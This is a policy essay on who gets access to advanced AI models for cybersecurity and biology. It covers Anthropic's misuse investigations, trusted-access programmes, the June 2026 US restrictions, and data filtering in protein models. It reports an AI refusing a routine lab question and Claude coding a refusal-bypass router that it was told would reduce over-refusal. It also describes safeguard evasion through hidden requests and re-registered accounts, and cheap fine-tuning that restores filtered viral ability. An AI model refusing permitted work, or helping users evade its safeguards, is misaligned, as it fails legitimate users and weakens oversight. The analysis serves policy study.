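The first began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide their requests.

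In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models limited the researcher to older, weaker ones, whose help Anthropic judged to be mostly clerical. In the third, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how poxviruses evade immunity. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

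The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. In one, a researcher was searching a collection of molecules for painkillers and antidepressants, but the collection also included starting points for paralysing agents. In the other, a researcher told Claude to describe a toxin and some viral proteins vaguely in progress reports to a national research programme.

Anthropic identified all of these people as working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Some may not have known what their work was for, as in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

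Much of the suspicious behaviour has an innocent explanation. A scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide their location to use Claude, even for harmless research. Someone may write a vague progress report to conceal a weapon or to protect an unpublished discovery. The military institute is more worrying, though armies also pay for vaccines. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, so a link to such an institution is poor evidence of a weapons project.

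Together, the signs justified an investigation. They also justified closing the accounts, because the users had broken Anthropic's rules about location, which was the reason Anthropic gave for the bans in the toxin cases. A developer is wise to act on a violation it can prove, but such a ban isn't evidence that the research was dangerous, since a scientist studying crop yields from the same location would have broken the same rule.

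Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgement because it withheld the names, countries and most technical details. A social media user quoted in The National (2026) fairly complained that the company's claims could not be verified. Publishing the names could endanger scientists who may be innocent, but an independent reviewer could examine the records in confidence.

Anthropic concludes that developers can safely provide the most advanced biological help only through programmes for trusted users, supported by retained records. The cases partly support limiting this help to trusted users, because the classifiers could not separate good from bad uses of toxin research. But none of these scientists had been vetted through such a programme, so the cases don't show that vetting would have worked better. The bird-flu researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, and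 a similar person in a country Anthropic serves might well have passed vetting.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

Closing an account does not always keep its user out. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days of being banned, and later used subscriptions registered to new identities. The operator also changed the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator described it as a way to reduce over-refusal. A trusted-access programme makes it harder to return, since a banned person has to pass an identity check again. Removal therefore has more serious consequences for people in these programmes, including those removed by mistake.

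Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its Cyber Verification Program at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The program's guide does not commit Anthropic to giving a warning, reasons or an appeal. Rejected applicants can reapply, but the guide does not offer this option to users Anthropic has removed.

OpenAI gives its business customers more means to appeal. Under Private Safety Processing, a customer can compare an alert with its own records and share the relevant exchanges if it wants to appeal. An individual on Daybreak who meets an unexpected block can send the details to support staff, but the staff may be unable to restore access, as the users who lost it through OpenAI's fault discovered.

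Retained records can protect an innocent user in an appeal. A penetration tester, for example, can point to earlier messages that set out the client's permission. If nobody kept those messages, neither side can reconstruct what happened.

A developer has good reason not to explain exactly what triggered a removal, because an attacker could use the explanation to avoid detection next time. It can still tell the user which rule it applied and what general kind of activity was involved. It can also give the user immediate access to the ordinary model and have someone who did not make the first decision review the case by a fixed date. These steps give an attacker little help, and they mean that an honest researcher removed by mistake loses days of work rather than a whole project. Notifying the user promptly also helps the developer if someone has stolen the account, because the owner can identify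 the requests they did not make.

Some users lose access even though no one suspects them of misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that a US export order in June shut down some versions of Mythos. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off, while early testers such as Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept the preview version. Two weeks later, the US government allowed Anthropic to supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic could not have restored ENISA's access on appeal, because the order came from the US government.

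## Who is left out, and who has the authority to decide

ENISA lost Mythos because it was not American, whatever its conduct or its security. Many other people never get access in the first place, because they work alone or because the developer knows nothing about their university. Critics of these exclusions appeal to different standards of fairness:

- Equal treatment: the developer applies the same rules to everyone, so two applicants with the same evidence get the same answer.
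- Equal opportunity to qualify: equally trustworthy applicants have about the same chance of proving that they are trustworthy.
- Priority for greatest need: access goes first to the people who would be worst off without it.

An access rule can treat applicants with the same evidence alike and still reject qualified people in one group more often than in another. Suppose a developer admits any penetration tester who has a public credit for finding a security flaw. Of 500 honest testers at well-known firms, 400 have such a credit. Of 500 equally honest and skilled testers elsewhere, only 100 do. The rule turns away 20% of the testers at well-known firms and 80% of the others. The developer could admit more of the others by accepting weaker proof from them, but then two people with the same evidence would get different answers.

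### Lone testers and new firms

Both Anthropic and OpenAI keep individuals in their lowest cybersecurity tier. A bug hunter with ten years of accepted reports can't use that record to qualify for a higher tier, though it may be better evidence of good conduct than a new firm could offer. The companies have some reason for the rule, since an organisation can supervise its staff and a home computer may be easier to break into. That would justify requiring better security from individuals, but not excluding those who meet the requirement. At Anthropic, a bug hunter who registers a one-person company can in principle qualify for Red Team Access, even though the person and the computer haven't changed.

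Anthropic's published list of proofs supports equal treatment, because a rejected firm can see what it lacked. It does less for equal opportunity, since certificates cost money and a new firm cannot have a year of history, however careful its staff are. Early access also helps a firm build the record it needs for later access. Partners in Project Glasswing found thousands of flaws with Mythos Preview, and a firm that reports such flaws under its own name earns public credits. A firm with only a public model will find these credits harder to earn. Anthropic could correct for this by accepting a supervised test of skill in place of a credit.

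Access under these rules depends little on need. Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners largely by how many people an attack on them could affect, which is a sensible measure of benefit but favours large organisations. A rural hospital serves fewer people but usually has worse protection. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate.

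A hospital with no security staff can do little with access to a restricted model. OpenAI's action plan for cyber defence, as TechInformed describes it, would therefore reach more defenders through intermediaries, such as industry bodies and companies that manage security for others. This would help such a hospital more than relaxed entry rules would, because it would be protected without having to qualify for access or learn to use the model. But the approach depends on an intermediary finding small hospitals worth serving.

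### Laboratories outside the United States

In biology, exclusion depends more on country. OpenAI now accepts GPT-Rosalind customers from outside the US, but its free plan for academic laboratories covers only US universities. A university laboratory in Nigeria can apply as an ordinary organisation, but it would have to pay for the access a US university laboratory gets free.

OpenAI may have a limited budget for free seats and find American universities the easiest to check. A reviewer may not know whom to call about a foreign laboratory, and a developer can rely less on contracts and police cooperation abroad. These are difficulties for the developer, but they are not evidence of whether the applicant is honest.

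Judged by need, this preference for American laboratories is nearly backwards. Scientists who live where Lassa fever is endemic have the most to gain from help with a vaccine, and their neighbours suffer if the work is late. Those neighbours would probably also suffer first if someone used a model to make the virus more dangerous, so these applicants should still be vetted, and their need is a reason to spend more effort on it. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense comes closest to doing so, since it accepts teams from any country and pays for their use, though the participants it has named are mostly American or already well connected.

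Carter and Butchello want the platforms that host biological tools to use "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria". They also want flexibility for poorer institutions, and a developer could provide both by publishing acceptable substitutes for each proof it requires from applicants. If the published list accepted a letter from a national public health agency in place of approval by an American biosafety committee, reviewers would have to accept such a letter from everyone, and a laboratory in Nigeria would know what to ask for. Carter and Butchello also recommend that funders provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, which could leave academic developers more money for reviewing applicants.

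### Three possible gatekeepers

Developers make most of these choices at present. A government could make them instead, or a body independent of both.

| Gatekeeper | Knowledge | Accountability | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sees users' requests and holds the test results; knows little about applicants' pasts or about secret threats | Answers to owners, customers and regulators; rejected applicants have few rights | Earns money from users and may compete with them |
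| Government | Has criminal records and intelligence; depends on the developer for many technical details | Courts, legislators and voters can check it if they know what it decided and why | May favour domestic firms, punish critics or want the capability for itself |
| Independent body | Must get its evidence from developers and governments | Could have a duty to publish its rules and hear appeals | Depends on who funds it and who sits on its board |

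OpenAI has argued against letting any central authority, including itself, decide who can use these models. In April it said it wanted to automate decisions to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access". Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* reports that the company also opposes restricting the models to a limited group of approved partners. But OpenAI still approves organisations one by one for its most permissive models.

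Whoever writes the access rules is still deciding centrally, although OpenAI could answer that it objects to arbitrary choices and not to rules. Automation can remove a reviewer's whims, but it doesn't change who has the authority. OpenAI's practice fits a more modest principle of deciding centrally about as few people as possible, and only for the most dangerous models. That policy is reasonable, and rejected applicants could argue with it more easily if OpenAI described it that way.

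### Anthropic's drug programme

A developer's judgement is harder to trust when the developer does the same kind of work that it restricts. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked and announced that it would run its own drug programmes. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, describes a laboratory that the company has built in the San Francisco Bay Area for physical experiments. Anthropic has also bought a biology startup, Coefficient Bio, reportedly for about $400 million in stock, and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis sits on Anthropic's board.

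Two people familiar with the work told Reuters that Anthropic has a trust problem, because customers may worry that it will learn from them while competing with them. The blocks add another worry, because a biologist at a rival company who asks Fable 5 for help with their work gets a weaker model's answer, while Anthropic's own scientists may face no such limit.

Anthropic responds that it is not "competing with pharma and biotech companies", Deutscher reports. It plans preclinical work, the stage before trials in people, on diseases that drug companies find unprofitable. It also thinks that taking part in real drug programmes is the best way to find what slows them down, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*. A spokesperson told Reuters that the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery, but did not elaborate.

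The history is also evidence against a commercial motive for the blocks. Anthropic introduced its biology classifiers in May 2025, more than a year before it announced the drug programmes, and it loses business when biologists switch to other models because of the classifiers. It also sells to large drug companies, including Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk.

But the promise to work on neglected diseases would not reassure everyone, because academic laboratories study those diseases too and are among the applicants who find it hardest to get access. A researcher studying Lassa fever could be competing with Anthropic even if Novartis is not. A conflict of interest also does not require bad faith, since staff who sincerely believe in caution may feel less urgency about narrowing a filter when the delay does not slow their own colleagues' work.

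The same difficulty exists in cybersecurity. Anthropic sells Claude Security and OpenAI sells Codex Security, and each company also decides which other security firms may use its most permissive models.

Anthropic could reduce the suspicion by publishing the rules its own scientists follow and having someone with no stake in the drug programmes review competitors' applications. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. An access programme only controls outsiders, so it does nothing about those uses.

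### The June 2026 restrictions

For several weeks in June and July, the US government made some of the decisions that developers usually make. Under Trump's order of 2 June, a developer could ask whether a new model was a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government the model up to 30 days before any other partner received it, and work with officials to choose those partners. Participation was voluntary, and the order authorised no mandatory licensing. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House posted that it was not overseeing AI models, because such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

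On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released only days before. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

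The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", reportedly about 100 organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). These were known organisations that already had permission to use the stronger abilities. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable because the government was worried that anyone who learned how to get around the safeguards could use those abilities anonymously.

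The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Bloomberg reported that officials approved the customers one at a time (cited in The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government requested the limit and that the model had not reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

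Commerce lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, according to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. Mythos 5 still went only to selected US organisations, and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the company had to keep negotiating over access for the other members of Glasswing, including foreign ones. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

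### The security case for government control

A developer earns the revenue from a release, while other people suffer most of the harm if attackers misuse the model. Officials may know about a foreign intelligence service's plans and be unable to tell the developer. A government can also impose the same limit on every company under its jurisdiction, so that none of them gains by releasing first.

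Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) doubts much of the administration's legal reasoning but accepts that public evidence supported its fear of foreign military-intelligence services using the models. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming Washington in April by describing Mythos as, in effect, a cyber weapon. A senior official later accused the company of "recklessness" in its response to the reported weakness, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

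Some people in the industry agreed with part of the outcome. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Mike Britton of the security company Abnormal AI calls the release of Mythos to a vetted set of US organisations "the right model". Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is transparent, fair and set out in law.

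These are good arguments for letting a government stop a release, but weaker ones for letting it approve customers individually. Officials know which companies run critical systems, but a list of 20 customers leaves out nearly all of them.

### Objections from allies, firms and civil-liberties groups

The June order showed allied countries that an American official could cut off their defenders' access overnight. On 1 June, eleven days before the letter, the European Commission had confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land. Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the shutdown came as the G7 countries were meeting. One industry commentator told ITPro that bringing Fable back might not be enough to regain trust abroad.

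Nationality is also a poor guide to risk. A ban based on it is easy to write into an order, but it excludes a Canadian engineer at Anthropic along with a Russian spy, and it lets an American criminal through. An attacker who can steal a login or rent an American server will get past the ban more easily than an honest foreign employee will. Security agencies would reply, correctly, that they cannot investigate every foreign user, but a ban limited to particular countries would have been less crude.

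The companies also objected. OpenAI accepted the limit on Sol but did not want this kind of government process to become the default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and from partners abroad. OpenAI's own access tiers also do this to some extent, but OpenAI at least publishes a way to apply, whereas a company left off the government's list had nowhere to apply.

Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook's parent company, read Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity thought the order had a factual basis. His conclusion matches Anthropic's, and he had less at stake than the company did. The government has not published the evidence needed to check its claims.

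In July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, about a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the story, but he told the House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He acknowledged that no other department had reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review.

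It is uncertain whether the law allowed the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that export rules let Commerce control the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a person who sends Fable 5 a question never receives its weights or code. Commerce could respond that a user who asks enough questions can train a copy of the model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exempt compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and that a bill now before Congress would give the department the power it appears to have assumed. Lawfare, by contrast, considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

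An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. It argues, among other things, that the model and its answers may count as "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects for the sake of free expression. People use these models to read and write, so a government that can withdraw one by private letter has some power over both, even if the courts reject that argument.

Many critics objected more to the secrecy and unequal treatment than to the legal basis. Representative Lori Trahan complained of "No law. No process. No oversight." The libertarian Cato Institute warned that AI companies would have to keep worrying about creative enforcement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation about retaliation. The Pentagon had earlier named the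 company a security risk after Anthropic raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. The limit on OpenAI's Sol two weeks later is some evidence against retaliation, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

The R Street Institute objected that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. This is a serious problem for weights that anyone can copy, but a hosted model does have a chokepoint. Anthropic cut off access within hours, but nobody could cut it off for foreigners alone.

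The administration has since made its process more regular but not much more open. In August Fortune (2026) reported that the White House planned to show its framework for vetting models only to participating companies. The framework is supposedly voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it. The June order also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a defender whom officials leave off a list cannot appeal under it.

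A government may have conflicts of interest as well. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was discussing a government stake in the company. If the government took one, it would be approving releases by a company it partly owned and by that company's competitors. The NSA decides which models the framework covers, but it also exploits software flaws to gather intelligence and might prefer that some flaws stay unpatched.

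### Independent gatekeepers

Anthropic complained that the government acted without notice or adequate reasons. The same complaint applies, on a smaller scale, to Anthropic's power to remove people from its own Cyber Verification Program. If either the government or Anthropic removes a researcher by mistake, that researcher needs a third party to appeal to.

Independent bodies already supply some evidence about applicants, such as CREST's accreditation of testing firms, but the developer still decides who gets access. A stronger version of this arrangement would let an outside body certify applicants for several developers at once and hear appeals from those a developer had refused. A small laboratory could then prove its credentials once instead of separately to each developer.

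If a single body decided access for all developers, one mistaken refusal could shut an applicant out everywhere. If established security firms ran the body, they might set standards that new competitors could not meet. A body that depended on developers for its budget would find it hard to overrule them. Applicants would therefore need a right to a second review, and at least some board members should come from groups that the current rules tend to exclude, such as freelance testers and scientists in poorer countries.

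An independent body would be too slow in an emergency and would lack secret intelligence, so a government should probably keep the power to halt a release at once. The halt would expire by a set deadline unless officials justified it to a court or to an independent reviewer with security clearance. In June, such a reviewer could have run the Amazon report's technique on both Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 and established within days whether Fable 5 gave an attacker anything new.

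## Restriction of training data and open biological models

Companies, governments and independent bodies can decide who uses a model only while someone controls the computers it runs on. Most biological design tools are not restricted in this way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, catalogued 1,196 biological models and found that only 3.8% were available solely through a programming interface, where a developer could check accounts.

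The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes specialised biological models as typically open-weight, but Epoch AI found downloadable weights for only about 23% of the models it counted. More came with the code for running the model (58%) or the training data (46%). Someone with the training data and a published description of a model may be able to build an equivalent. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *ReproBAIT* that AI coding agents could rebuild some published tools but had limited success with a highly complex one.

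Most of these models are also small, with between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Universities build the great majority of them. Where Epoch AI could estimate the computing used in training, it ranged from about a day on a single chip to several million dollars' worth. Developers often build on one another's models. Fifty-eight models in the catalogue are adapted from ESM-2, a family of protein models, so a hazardous ability in ESM-2 could pass to dozens of them.

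Few developers of such tools take precautions. Excluding the leading language models, only 1.4% of the catalogue has any documented safeguard. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 advanced tools, which found that those with more potential for misuse were no harder to obtain than the rest.

### Leaving viruses out

A developer who plans to publish a model can still choose its training data. That choice matters a great deal in biology because biological AI models work by finding patterns in large datasets. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that they will continue to depend on such data. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data limits the field more than a shortage of computing power does.

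The developers of the protein model ESM3 left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the version they published. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, so they removed much more than human pathogens. Both models did poorly on viral tasks as a result. The developers made these decisions voluntarily. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have to make "their best guess" because no expert-backed guidance exists on which data is dangerous. A developer who excludes too much data may make a model less useful to plant virologists without making anyone safer.

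Some developers of language models also filter their training data, and early results were encouraging. In an August 2025 announcement, the researcher Stephen Casper said that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts" (University of Oxford, 2025). The study, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2026), used a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Restoring what the filter had removed took up to 10,000 steps of further training, whereas a few hundred steps can undo protections added after the main training.

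Casper's description now looks too strong. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of those 10,000 steps at under $100 for someone who already has suitable text and the skill to use it.

### The AI Security Institute's study of protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, wanted to know whether filtering is more robust in biological models. Other researchers improved Evo 2 by training it on viral genomes, but this did not answer the question. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody could tell how much of the ability lost to filtering had returned.

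The AISI team therefore trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same models. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and four filters. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the entries in the training database. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8% of entries. The team then tested three skills:

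- **Filling in hidden amino acids.** With the widest filter, a model with 650 million parameters was as uncertain about viral proteins as if it had about 17% more amino acids to choose among. The narrowest filter raised its uncertainty by about 11%.
- **Ranking mutations by their effect.** The team compared each model's ranking with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Removing all viral proteins lowered the largest model's average score on viral proteins by 0.124.
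- **Predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch.** The largest model's precision fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins after the same filtering.

Performance on other proteins hardly changed, and it rose by 0.6 points on the folding test. The narrow filter had almost two-thirds of the wide filter's effect on the first test while removing about one-fortieth as much data.

Filtering also had more effect on larger models. The filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at ranking viral mutations between the smallest and largest sizes (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other proteins.

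Most of the loss in these averages came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Scores for the influenza family fell by only 0.018 across nine sets of measurements. Filtering can remove only an ability that the model would otherwise have had, and ESM-2 is weaker on viruses than other protein models are. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the claim that filtering can work than for the claim that it protects against the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic.

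The filters did much worse against further training. When the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing viral proteins, the models regained almost all of the lost performance. The computing cost $47 to $79 for the largest model and, at the same prices, about $15 for the model with 650 million parameters and little more than $1 for the one with 150 million. By a standard rule of thumb, training the largest model from scratch would have cost around $19,000, so undoing the filter took less than half of one per cent of the original computing.

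Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. The obstacle would probably be modest for today's biological tools. Even if the cost grew with the square of a model's size, restoring a tool with 40 billion parameters, which is very large for biology, would cost about $14,000. That might deter a curious amateur, but not a group with funding.

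The institute's summary calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". In the models the team tested, it was not durable. The results are less certain for other designs, because the team trained each model only once and stopped well before ESM-2's makers did, while the filter's effect was still growing. The tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The reported costs exclude finding and preparing the data, though most protein data is public.

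The low cost of restoring filtered knowledge also helps legitimate users. A vaccine laboratory with the right data and expertise can download a filtered model and train it on the viruses the laboratory studies for less than many textbooks cost. Filtering is therefore a reasonable default for published models, as long as nobody relies on it to stop a capable attacker.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

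Further training worked because the researchers had the missing sequences. The models learned about each viral family mainly from that family's own data, so an attacker without that data would find it much harder to undo a filter. This is the main argument for controlling the data as well as what each developer does with it.

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, propose governing biological data with five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The idea came out of the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the risks of genetic engineering (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*). The names recall laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers do not correspond, so a laboratory's biosafety level does not indicate the BDL of its data.

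| Level | Data covered | What a user would need |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Nothing |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | An account, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | An accredited identity and a hardware key |
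| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval for the particular use, within a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural strains | Screening in advance, and the strictest controls within such an environment |

Researchers in a secure environment can't take the data away. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a related paper, proposes also forbidding them to take out the weights of any model they train on highly hazardous data. The data rule would then also prevent anyone from publishing such a model with open weights.

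The same paper proposes that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. A project's lead scientist would classify the data before collecting it, and a committee would review that decision by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Unlike many earlier US research rules, these would bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants.

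Similar controls already apply to human genetic data, to protect privacy. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees of agency staff decide who may see individual genetic records. Decisions can take months, and researchers have complained that some seemed arbitrary or aimed at unpopular lines of study. Appeals are difficult or impossible. The new proposal sets deadlines and allows appeals to address these failings.

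A British precedent, OpenSAFELY, has gone more smoothly. Set up in 2020, the platform lets researchers analyse patients' health records without seeing them. According to Pannu, it covers 95% of the UK population and has been well received. But platforms like this mostly run statistical analyses, and nobody has shown that they can be used to train large AI models.

The rules would apply only to new data, so existing databases would stay open. In *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Pannu, the host estimates that about 1% of data would face extra restrictions. That estimate refers to data linking pathogens' sequences to dangerous traits, and BDL-1 would add lighter controls on many ordinary viral sequences. Epoch AI could identify the training data of 1,009 models in its catalogue, and 38 of them had used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences.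 The new rules would barely affect most people who build biological models, but a virologist might have to deal with them every week.

### Public data, outbreaks and small laboratories

Rules for new data would not remove data that is already on the internet. Maiwald and colleagues restored their models mostly with the kind of sequences that anyone can download, and the proposal would leave those sequences publicly available.

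Supporters of the levels can answer that an attacker would gain more from data that is still scarce. A sequence alone seldom reveals how easily a virus spreads. To predict that, a model probably needs data from experiments that connect sequences to traits, and these experiments take money and expertise. The proposal reserves its strictest controls for such data. But *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* acknowledges that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will function. If later models do this reliably, controls on experimental data will protect much less than the proposal assumes.

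Pannu also argues that small barriers would make a difference, because anyone can now download this data anonymously. Governments have little use for a weapon that would infect their own people, so Pannu worries more about terrorist groups and lone attackers, whom an identity check is more likely to deter. This is a good argument for restricting a dataset that only one institution holds, but it no longer applies once any approved user leaks a copy.

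The levels could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, applies them to the first weeks of 2020. Scientists shared the virus's genome on 10 January. Within weeks, others were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Such work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Vaccine makers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposal would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January an expert panel would have had to call the outbreak significant before anyone knew how far it would spread.

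Most of this difficulty would go away if the default were reversed, so that data on a newly discovered human virus stayed open unless the panel voted to restrict it. Attackers could then read the early findings, but so could every laboratory working on a test or a vaccine, and the laboratories would need them more urgently.

Either kind of exception begins only when the outbreak does. Pannu points out that the designers of the COVID-19 vaccines knew to target the virus's spike protein because of years of research on the earlier SARS virus. Under the levels, vetted coronavirus specialists could still use comparable data, but a team that turned to coronaviruses for the first time in an emergency would not have seen that data before.

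The global system for tracking influenza depends on national laboratories choosing to submit their sequences, and some might submit fewer if doing so meant more paperwork. These sequences would mostly be BDL-1, the level with the lightest controls. Those controls probably also achieve the least, since so many viral sequences are already public. The board could drop BDL-1 with little loss of safety and spare surveillance laboratories most of the paperwork.

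Access would also be unequal, because secure environments are expensive to run and some of the proposed protections need specialised hardware that few academic laboratories have. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* therefore proposes that Congress fund a shared platform, with user fees helping to cover its running costs. Poorly funded laboratories might benefit, because the platform would give them computing power they could not otherwise afford.

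The platforms help only laboratories that can get access to them. The proposal draws on American institutions, with the hope that other countries will adopt similar rules. If they don't, scientists there could publish the data that the proposal restricts. If only rich countries build the platforms, a laboratory in Nigeria might have to ask a foreign committee for data on Lassa virus, including data from Nigerian patients. The board could prevent this by guaranteeing access for qualified laboratories in the country where the samples were collected.

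### Gates on hosted models when open ones are available

Restrictions on training data would affect future models, but people can already download models that substitute for restricted ones. How long access controls on a hosted model stay useful therefore depends on how far open models lag behind it.

Open models trail closed models by three to six months in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long open models take to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's average of four months.

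The lag is somewhat longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares GLM-5.3, the best open model at the time, with earlier closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which later matched the five-month-old Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks, so the gap may have narrowed since.

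None of these estimates is specific to biology, where the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test in which several models were given a question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, answered, and DeepSeek's report cost five cents. A molecular biologist scored the open models' best reports at 85%, compared with 75% for Opus 5.

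A single question cannot establish which model is best, but it does show that a researcher may lose little by switching models, at least for routine work. This may not hold for the most closely guarded biological abilities, because a good answer to an ordinary laboratory question is weak evidence that a model could help with a new weapon.

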